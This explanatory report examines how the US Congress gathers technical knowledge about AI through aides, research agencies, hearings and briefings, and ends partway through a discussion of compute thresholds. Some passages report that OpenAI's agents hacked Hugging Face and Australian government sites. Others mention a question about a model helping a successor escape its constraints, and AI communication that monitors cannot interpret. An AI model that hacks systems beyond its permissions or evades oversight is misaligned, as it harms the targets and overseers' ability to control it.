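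The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) gives examples of congressional aides using AI. One Republican aide said that his appropriations subcommittee had used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment and left in the words "Claude responded". Most of the aides interviewed said they didn't know the rules on AI, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them.

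When a committee asks a chatbot to suggest witnesses and questions about AI, it is taking advice from the product of a company it may regulate. There is no published evidence that any chatbot has favoured its maker in such suggestions, and a good aide will check them. But an aide who used the chatbot because they didn't know the field will find it hard to notice a missing witness or question.

Senate staff also lack approval to use AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and are at the centre of current safety debates. In a notice obtained by NPR, the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, approved three chat tools, from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but did not authorise agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. House rules are looser, and a House aide said they permit tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in various situations.

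The Senate's caution about AI agents is easy to defend after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Daniel Schuman, who runs the think tank American Governance Institute, agreed that such tools could leak data. He thought the bigger obstacle was that officials would be blamed if something went wrong, which gave them an incentive to refuse most requests. Running an agent on a separate computer with no Senate files would let aides learn what it does without risking the chamber's data.

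Aides need more than familiarity with AI tools to write a law about them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer for its article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him with little direction beyond a boss who "wants to do something on AI".

### Congress's own researchers

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions in confidence and writes reports for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), best known for auditing federal programmes, also has a science and technology team. In a 2023 report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella described how both agencies shrank after Congress cut its own budget. Between 1994 and 2015, GAO lost nearly 35 per cent of its staff and CRS more than 27 per cent. Congressional committees lost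 over 1,000 positions in three decades.

GAO has since rebuilt some of that capacity. Its science team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023. The agency produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and the enlarged team produced 46 assessments and short explainers by 2022. These totals aren't strictly comparable, because an explainer takes less work. The team covers science and technology generally, so its size doesn't show how many people work on AI.

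Kornberg and Kinsella cite research in which aides from both parties trusted the support agencies. Even the most ideological aides trusted them twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. In a 2016 survey, 81 per cent of senior staff called access to nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with the access they had.

The shortage may be less severe than these figures suggest. In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study the science advice it receives. The academy found a "modest gap" in the help Congress gets with finding and contacting leading experts, according to the American Institute of Physics. Interviewees wanted a standing list of experts and more personal advice from CRS. But the academy finished its work before ChatGPT was released, and demand for advice on AI has surely risen since.

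Kornberg and Kinsella use a Boeing project to illustrate what can happen when Congress relies on the seller for technical facts. Between 2005 and 2011, the government spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of cameras and sensors at the border. Testimony in 2007 described the technology as "proven". Evidence of technical problems was available that year, but nobody seems to have raised it in congressional oversight, and the government later cancelled the project. Kornberg and Kinsella chose this case to make their point, however, and informed overseers miss problems too.

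### Could AI do some of the research?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has tried to use AI to clear its backlog of bill summaries. Over two years it tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Its director, Karen Donfried, gave the figures to the House Administration Committee in summer 2026, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. She asked for $1.6 million a year for more specialised models and five data scientists and developers.

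The result is a good reason to read a chatbot's summary of a bill before publishing it. A bill is often a list of small changes to existing laws, so even a writer who has the bill's full text can get the summary wrong without knowing the law it amends.

A summary could fail for dull or incoherent writing as well as for a false statement, so the figure doesn't mean that 97 per cent of the summaries contained factual errors. Donfried's account also didn't include a comparable pass rate for first drafts by junior analysts. Models improve every few months, so some of the results from a two-year trial will be for older models. CRS plans to test five products in the 2027 fiscal year, including ChatGPT and Claude.

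Donfried had an interest in the answer too, because a failed trial supports both a request for money and the case for keeping human analysts. But she also explained, in the Committee on House Administration's record of the hearing, that CRS had begun to divide the work into steps and look for those that AI could do. One step is to identify which bills are going to the floor so that analysts can summarise them first. If CRS gets the money, it may also train a model on legislative data.

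Donfried advised members to consult the Congressional Research Service before using AI for policy analysis, because she wasn't confident in the models' accuracy. Many offices already use chatbots for research, and few have anyone whose job is to check the results to a standard as strict as hers.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

For 23 years, Congress had an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose only job was to explain technology. When Congress created it in 1972, members worried mostly about their dependence on the executive branch. During the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in federal agencies.

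The office answered to a board of twelve legislators, divided equally by chamber and party. A committee, the board or the office's director could request a study, and the board decided whether to go ahead. A small team then wrote the report with advice from a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders, who usually included people from industry, labour and consumer groups. Up to 100 other reviewers might comment on the draft before the board approved its release. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) put the average cost of a study at $500,000 and the time at one to two years.

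The office's reports set out several policy options and left the choice to Congress, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. The office produced about 750 publications, counting background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

The office had critics on both sides. In the 1970s, some on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House, while a Republican member of its board resigned and complained that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated it. The journalist Donald Lambro called its studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy" in a 1980 book. But a 1977 GAO review, cited by the history website Bunk, credited the office with "significant contributions".

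The most damaging dispute was over President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. In 1984, the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter that rated the chance of success as remote. The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw it, citing errors, and some critics alleged that it revealed secrets. According to Warner, who wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation, critics also said that the office should never have hired Carter because he was unsympathetic to missile defence.

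Warner also described a gap in the office's procedure, which required the board to approve full reports but not background papers like Carter's. The paper had cost $29,700, and the director could spend up to $30,000 without asking the board. Many readers took the paper for the office's official judgement. Warner favoured the missile programme, so he was not neutral, but he accepted that Congress had a legitimate need for such an office.

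Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, and under Speaker Newt Gingrich they stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reported savings of $22 million a year and the loss of 200 jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the main argument for closing it was that it duplicated work that GAO, CRS, the National Academies and universities could do. Critics also called its reports expensive, biased and too slow for the legislative calendar.

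GAO's science team later grew, which suggests that other agencies had not fully replaced the office. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the GAO team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) describes the old office as nonideological and a resounding success, but leaves out its disputes with both parties.

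The complaint about the office's speed matters most for AI. At the recent pace, the leading model would change between seven and fifteen times while the office completed one report, so any chapter comparing models would be out of date on publication. The office would be better suited to questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether tests can reliably detect dangerous abilities, or how a licensing system might work. Its staff also briefed members and testified at hearings, which took far less time than writing a report.

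Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it, although an equivalent today would probably cost several times as much. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending law included no money for it.

### Fellows and lobbyists

Outside programmes supply some of the missing expertise. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices. Hammond's foundation runs a fellowship for mid-career conservative staff. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, which includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

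Critics object that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. A fellow may help an office decide which risks deserve a bill, so the views of whoever pays or selects the fellow could influence legislation. Kosar still thinks the programmes do more good than harm, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. He asks why Congress relies on private money for "brain power" that it could hire itself.

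So far the critics have relied mostly on evidence of who is connected to whom. To show that fellows skew policy, someone would have to compare the bills and questions of offices that had industry-linked fellows with those of similar offices that didn't. An office that turns a fellow away may instead rely on company briefings, where the conflict of interest is larger but easier to see.

Lobbyists reach far more offices than fellows do. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Their share of all federal lobbyists rose from 11 to 26 per cent, and by 2025 there were almost seven of them for each member of Congress.

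The count of AI lobbyists comes from a search of lobbying disclosures for terms related to artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. It includes anyone who reported such work at least once during the year, so a lobbyist who raised AI in a single meeting counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. It misses people who described their work in other words, such as "energy infrastructure".

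In 82 per cent of the pairings between an AI lobbyist and a client, the client was a company or trade group. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most AI lobbyists, at 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Other top clients include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, which probably care more about the rules for using AI than about when OpenAI may release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the top 30. Together they spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, compared with $26 million for Meta and $16.5 million for Google, though these sums cover lobbying on all issues, not just AI.

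Tanglis and O'Grady's lobbying count can't establish their conclusion that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, because lobbyists also gather where a law already looks likely, and Congress has struggled to pass many kinds of legislation in these years. The count is better evidence about where members get their facts. A lobbyist can say only true things and still leave out the test that went badly, and an office without its own expert may not know to ask about it.

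## What do congressional hearings on AI find out?

When a lobbyist doesn't mention a bad test result, it is usually in a private meeting. At a hearing, a member of Congress can ask about that result in public, a stenographer records the answer, and lying can be a crime. How much members learn depends on who testifies, how long each member has for questions, and whether the member is trying to get information or to produce a video clip.

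### How a hearing works

Committees hold hearings to gather views on legislation, oversee federal agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, consider the president's nominees. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, explains that members and staff suggest witnesses but the chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whom to invite. Since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing, so even if the chair wants to hear only from AI companies, the minority can call their critics.

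The minority party in Congress can't make the majority hold a hearing. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted to question AI chief executives under oath, but only Speaker Mike Johnson could make that happen, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). The Democrats had to send written questions instead. They will choose the hearings themselves once they take control of Congress in January, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports.

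A witness can decline an invitation to testify without legal penalty. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) reports that Altman met lawmakers in Washington in July and told reporters he supported federal AI legislation. Two months later, he turned down an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Executives can still influence members in private meetings, which leave no transcript for anyone to check.

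A subpoena compels a witness to appear. Some committee chairs can issue one alone, while others need a committee vote or the minority's agreement. The threat of a subpoena may be enough. In December the Senate Banking Committee approved one for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used only if he failed to appear on the agreed date.

Time limits probably do the most damage to technical questioning. House members normally get five minutes each in the first round, and Senate committees usually allow five to seven. That time includes the answers, so a witness can use up a member's turn by explaining something slowly. A member who starts by asking how long a safety test lasted may run out of time before asking what the testers left out.

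In the House transcripts that Ban and colleagues studied, the average witness spoke about 1,923 words, or roughly 13 minutes at an ordinary speaking pace. If the opening statement takes five minutes, about eight remain for answers to the whole committee. House rules allow longer rounds of up to an hour per witness, divided equally between the parties, and let staff ask the questions. A staff lawyer with half an hour could follow one test from its design to its result. Committees seldom use this option, perhaps because members would have to give up their own time on camera.

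Committee chairs can put witnesses under oath, which makes a deliberate lie about an important fact perjury. Knowingly false statements to a congressional investigation can be crimes even without an oath. The threat of prosecution works best on questions about the past, such as whether a model went through a review. It does little to improve forecasts, and it may encourage witnesses to say they don't remember. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave House committee leaders a long closed-door interview in December, Representative Brian Mast said the phrase they had heard most often was either "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

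Members can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing. These suit technical subjects better, because the company can look up an exact figure and the member can ask for documents. But lawyers usually help write the answers, and nobody can follow up on an evasion immediately. Members also write to companies without a hearing, as the House Democrats did. One of their 23 questions to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints, which would be hard to pursue in a five-minute turn.

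Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions on September 9 about its agents' attack on Hugging Face and requested records. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson responded by pointing to the report the company had already published. Hawley's deadline was October 1, one day after his subcommittee's hearing on the subject, so the senators couldn't count on having the answers when they questioned witnesses.

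### Which witnesses bring information?

Ban and colleagues collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. Of the witnesses they could classify, 25 per cent were federal officials, 17 per cent came from companies, trade associations and farming groups, and 8 per cent came from universities and think tanks. Congress now hears from about a fifth as many witnesses as at the peak in the late 1970s.

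Ban and colleagues measured analytical information, meaning testable claims about a policy, by counting keywords in House transcripts from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. They took some keywords from a dictionary category for reasoning and others from statements in which members sought information. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The difference between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 words in an average testimony.

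This ranking is plausible, but the method measures vocabulary, not whether a claim is true. A story that turns out to matter, such as a parent's account of what a chatbot told their child, also adds nothing to the count.

Committees seek more expert testimony before they have settled on a bill. At House hearings without a bill attached, federal officials, researchers and companies made up a larger share of witnesses. Once a bill was under discussion, committees turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose testimony helps legislators judge who will support the bill. So a committee may hear less from technical experts when it is choosing the wording of a compute threshold than it did when its plans were still vague.

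Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from universities and think tanks was about 2 points higher. The drop in officials' share was concentrated on subjects that the president emphasised in State of the Union speeches. If the pattern holds in 2027, House hearings on AI will have slightly fewer Trump administration officials and slightly more academics. This would not be purely a gain, because officials who test models for the government may know things that no academic does.

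### What happened after the Office of Technology Assessment closed

After the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, congressional committees might have invited more outside scientists to testify, to replace the office's advice. They might also have invited fewer, because the office's staff had helped them find experts and make sense of the experts' disagreements.

Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, with other House committees. The two sets of committees showed no sign of diverging before the closure. Afterwards, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell at the two committees relative to the rest, by at least 24 per cent of the earlier average of 7.3 per cent. With ten witnesses at each hearing, that is about one fewer researcher in every six hearings.

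The direction of the change is more interesting than its size, because universities were supposed to fill the gap and instead testified less often. Congress had apparently needed some expertise of its own to make use of other people's. But two committees are a small basis for a general conclusion. Republicans also cut committee staff and took over the chairs in the same year. These changes affected every House committee, so the comparison should remove most of their influence, unless they affected the two science-heavy committees more than the others.

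### Do members listen to the experts they invite?

Members of Congress also grandstand more when they question researchers. For *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference abstract, the political scientists Ban, Park and You analysed hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018. They measured grandstanding and, separately, how far members engaged with the substance of a subject.

Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, particularly when the researchers came from think tanks or the hearing covered a polarised issue. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats overall and engaged less analytically, especially with university scholars. Members whose constituents had less formal education tended to grandstand more when questioning researchers.

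The abstract gives no effect sizes, and the transcripts end four years before ChatGPT's release. The party difference may not hold for AI, since Republicans such as Hawley have been among the AI companies' harshest critics. It is also unclear how much of the grandstanding is a reaction to expertise, because think tanks often lean politically and a member may be attacking a witness whom the other party invited to help its case.

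### Six Senate hearings, 2023 and 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI hearings. Leach examined all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony in total. She grouped passages of about three lines each into themes and wrote notes on the beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies need to lead it.

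Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her numbers are inconsistent. She reports 21 witnesses in one place and ten industry representatives out of 16 participants in another. Her appendix lists 21 people, with these labels:

| Leach's label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
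| Media industry | 3 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Government | 1 |

The industry's share of witnesses is 38 per cent on the narrowest count and 62 per cent on the widest. The widest count includes Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and criticised its safety work, though it would be odd to treat either as speaking for the industry. Even 38 per cent is more than twice the share of business witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data, although a hearing about AI will naturally include AI companies.

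Her best evidence is that witnesses' caveats were lost from one hearing to the next. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, left out this caveat when he listed curing cancer and developing technology to help stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

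This concerned Leach because senators might excuse present harms for the sake of unproven benefits. But she doesn't count how often senators dropped or kept a qualification. In another of her examples, Senator Dick Durbin kept most of the caution, speaking of AI's "positive potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

Leach has weaker evidence that senators took these ideas from the industry. She matches an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was already out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker made his remark at the first hearing and the executive testified at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed it from that testimony. Senators may have picked up the idea from industry figures elsewhere, or both speakers may have used a common cliché. To show influence, Leach would need to know what the senators believed before the hearings.

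Leach also criticizes AI more generally. She argues that models copy existing work without learning or understanding anything, and that the technology will never live up to the companies' promises. Her first claim has become harder to defend. By December 2026, AP was describing frontier models as solving complex, multi-step problems on their own. But the comparison between Altman and Blumenthal doesn't depend on her opinion of the technology. In 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its systems could not yet do these things. Blumenthal left that out, so his account was less accurate than the company's.

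### What the 2026 hearings drew out

Committees receive some facts in written testimony, before anyone asks a question. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses from Google, a start-up and an industry body at a hearing on June 4. In written testimony for that hearing, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a witness described a suspected Chinese-linked attacker that had used AI agents against Asian technology companies. An agent could map a target and switch between tools on its own. Other security researchers could investigate this claim.

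*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) covers the hearing on rogue agents that Hawley's subcommittee held on September 30. With Altman absent, Chris Painter gave the most detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. He is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the incident. METR had already published most of his figures in August. The hearing brought them to senators and the press but added few facts about the attack, and nobody there had the inside knowledge to explain why OpenAI had kept testing after it noticed the agents misbehaving.

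The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3. The hearing was about how Nvidia's chips reached China, not about releasing AI models, but it shows what senators can learn from a chief executive. AP's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling* reports that Huang revealed Nvidia had tried to check shipments to Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling. Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put it on a no-sale list. Much of the other questioning was about Huang's personal life, including a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials have linked to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe she was a spy.

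The table sorts some of the exchanges at the two hearings. An answer counts as a new checkable fact if records or other witnesses could confirm it and it does not appear to have been public before.

| Date | Question or remark | What came out | New checkable fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 30 | Hawley: why shouldn't developers pay for the damage their systems cause? | A debate about liability | No |
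| Sept 30 | Senator Ruben Gallego: would China really let rogue agents run loose? | A challenge to other senators' argument | No |
| Sept 30 | Gallego: how far away is AI communication that people can't interpret? | "Minus 12 months": researchers had seen it in an OpenAI model in 2025 | Checkable, but specialists already knew |
| Dec 3 | Questions about shipments to Megaspeed | Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks | Yes |
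| Dec 3 | Questions about whether Huang had told Nvidia's board of the relationship | He had not | Yes |
| Dec 3 | Senator Jim Banks: how does a report that Nvidia chips helped an attack on US troops make you feel? | "Terrible, sir" | No |
| Dec 3 | Senator Pete Ricketts: "I don't believe a single word that you say" | Nothing | No |

The table includes only exchanges that journalists chose to report, and journalists prefer dramatic ones, so it can't show what share of all questions were useful. The two questions that drew out new facts both asked what the witness or his company had done on a particular occasion, which suggests that such questions work. Neither required much technical knowledge. Gallego's more technical question about communication also got a clear answer, from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Asked how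 anyone could then monitor such systems, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable solution yet.

Some of the most useful evidence against Nvidia came from private interviews. The House committees questioned Huang on December 1 and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Members said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Teter told them that the Megaspeed executive had asked Huang for a job at Nvidia, which Huang had not mentioned. KIOS reports that Nvidia declined to comment. Separate interviews give members more time and let them compare accounts, but outsiders have to rely on what politicians say they heard.

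### The Sydney hearing

On October 6, six days after Hawley's hearing, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney about its agents' intrusions into government websites. The inquiry had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Altman declined again, but this time OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer.

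The committee asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers as soon as it discovered the breaches. Kwon answered that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He conceded this was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. An outside expert could have described the breaches but would probably not have known how staff decided whom to contact.

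Kwon also made several claims to the committee that could be checked. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, which had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. The New South Wales government can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, but only Anthropic can easily repeat its search.

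The Sydney hearing produced more information about a developer's conduct than the Washington hearing did, mainly because a senior insider attended. OpenAI had more immediate reasons to please Australia, whose government was considering further regulation and whose copyright law AI companies wanted relaxed. Legal power doesn't explain the difference between the hearings, because a Senate committee can subpoena an executive who lives in the United States, while an Australian committee has little practical means of compelling one to attend.

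Kwon had also flown in to apologise, so some of what he said came from a prepared message more than from the committee's questions. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) highlighted the company's admission that its initial responses "fell short". An apology can satisfy the public without explaining much, and sending someone less famous than Altman reduced the coverage.

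### The case for hearings with poor questions

Defenders of hearings can argue that the record is worth having even if many of the questions are bad. In May 2023 Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have had good reasons to change his mind, and because both statements are on the record, people can ask him what those reasons were. Leach's criticism of senators also depends on public transcripts.

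Testimony can restrict what a witness says or does later. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had learned to inform victims even when it had only partial information. If OpenAI waits several weeks next time, the committee can hold it to that promise. According to Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling*, Ricketts did something similar in December when he reminded Huang of his earlier statement to committee members that chip smuggling was not an issue. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China.

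Hearings may also put ideas on the agenda. Hawley's question about liability led to a discussion of what the law should require, though it produced no facts. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability, which would make companies pay without proof of fault, when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Ban and colleagues cite earlier research that found that information from hearings changed the content of bills. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a bill's sponsors may have held the hearing to promote changes they already wanted.

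All three benefits depend on someone using the testimony afterwards. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group on AI recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop the technology and safeguards for it. AP reported in September 2026 that Congress had done little to follow up.

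## Does technical knowledge change what legislators decide?

Legislators sometimes change their position on a policy after they learn more about it, according to several experiments on state and local officials. The changes were modest, and none of the experiments involved a vote on an AI law. The ideal test would brief a random half of Congress before a vote on frontier models and compare how the two halves voted. Nobody seems to have run this test, so the evidence comes from smaller experiments and from the AI laws legislators have passed or failed to pass.

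### Getting a legislator's attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest experiment about AI, which measured interest. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Three of the six versions stressed competition over technology, and the other three stressed ethics.

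Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. The percentages are relative, so if 5 in 100 offices had engaged with the control email, expert information would have raised that to about 6.4. In their summary of the study, Schiff and Schiff reported that offices in states without an AI law responded more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and resources.

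A click shows that somebody in the office wanted to know more, but that person may have been an aide who read for ten seconds or was looking for arguments to support a position the legislator already held. Even a legislator who studied the whole fact sheet might vote the same way, or change their vote and support a worse bill. To find out whether information improves decisions, researchers would need to measure something closer to the decisions themselves, such as whether informed legislators catch more mistakes in a bill.

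The success of the stories is another reason for caution, because if a story about one arrest attracts as much interest as a fact sheet, engagement is a poor measure of technical learning. A legislator may still learn something true and important about facial recognition from the story, but it won't help them judge a test of a model's hacking ability.

### Briefing legislators on real bills

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) came closer to measuring decisions. Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus of a Southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 bills about veterans. He briefed each of 76 legislators on four of the bills, chosen at random, explaining what problem each bill addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost. Each meeting took about 15 minutes.

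His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports raw cosponsorship rates of 13.5 per cent for bills he had briefed legislators on and 8.1 per cent for the others. That is about 16 extra cosponsorships across 304 pairings of a legislator with a briefed bill. Because he chose the bills at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect what legislators already liked.

Some of the bills may not have deserved the extra support, so it doesn't show that legislators' judgement improved. The most relevant result for oversight came from a single bill with a drafting flaw. Legislators whose briefing pointed out the flaw were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. Well-informed legislators should respond that way, but one bill is very little evidence.

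Zelizer also found that information increased polarisation. Briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill and did little to persuade those who weren't. If briefings on AI worked the same way, members who favour regulation would support it more confidently, while sceptics would not change their position.

Veterans' bills were also an unusually easy subject. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented a veterans' group, so Zelizer had little competition. Even so, legislators could fully understand a bill and still reject it because of its cost. One bill that would have helped students in military training keep their scholarships failed, probably because it would have cost the state more than $200,000 a year.

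One informed legislator can influence others, which is a reason not to worry too much about the average member's knowledge. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer said that for every five legislators a briefing persuaded, about three more followed a colleague who shared their office. The political scientist Christian Fong described a similar pattern in Congress. When a member joined a committee partway through a session, colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. But joining a committee gives a member power as well as knowledge, so some of those colleagues may have been returning favours.

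### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

Lobbyists also brief legislators. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether lobbyists' expertise changes legislators' positions. In 2016 they returned to the Southern legislature with the same kind of briefing, and a caucus staffer met some legislators while a citizen advocate for veterans met others. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills the staffer covered, 13.5 per cent of those the advocate covered, and 16.3 per cent of those in the control group.

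Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate. This is plausible and fits the trust congressional aides place in the support agencies. But the staffer happened to brief legislators on more of the popular bills. After adjusting for that, the staffer's effect shrank to 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero.

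In three further experiments, professional lobbyists emailed roughly 200 legislators in a Northern state about college funding and asked for supportive tweets. The emails had no detectable effect, but so few legislators tweeted that a small effect would have been hard to see. In all four experiments, the lobbyists contacted legislators after the bills were written. A lobbyist for an AI company may have much more influence while an aide is still deciding which models a bill should cover.

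### From beliefs to policies

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) found that local and state policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. In a national survey, he showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, including some that Republicans would tend to welcome and some that Democrats would.

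Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found Lee's study "nearly perfectly replicable". That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show that officials would behave the same way outside a survey. Politicians can annoy donors, voters and party leaders by taking a public position, a risk they don't face when answering a survey. This may be why Lee found that officials in both parties moved towards the evidence, while Zelizer, who studied public positions, found that information moved legislators' positions further apart.

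For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Towns whose mayors received this information were about 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters.

This is the strongest of these results, because it measures what governments did. But the conditions for adoption were close to ideal, since the letters were cheap, few people objected to them and a mayor could adopt them alone. A member of Congress who becomes convinced that frontier models need a licence still has to persuade majorities in two chambers, and some of the world's richest companies may object.

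### What compute thresholds assume

AI laws offer a more direct test, because a legislator's misunderstanding of the technology could end up in the text. Critics often point to compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York used 10^26 in their laws on frontier models.

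A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just over the threshold in the American rules. The developer therefore knows in advance that the law will apply, without having to test the model.

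The threshold is useful only if models trained with more compute are more capable, and more capable models are more dangerous. Both tend to be true. A fixed threshold also requires the compute needed for a given capability to stay the same, but that amount keeps falling as developers find better training methods and data.

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

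C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Here C(0) is the compute needed at the start. For a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives these figures:

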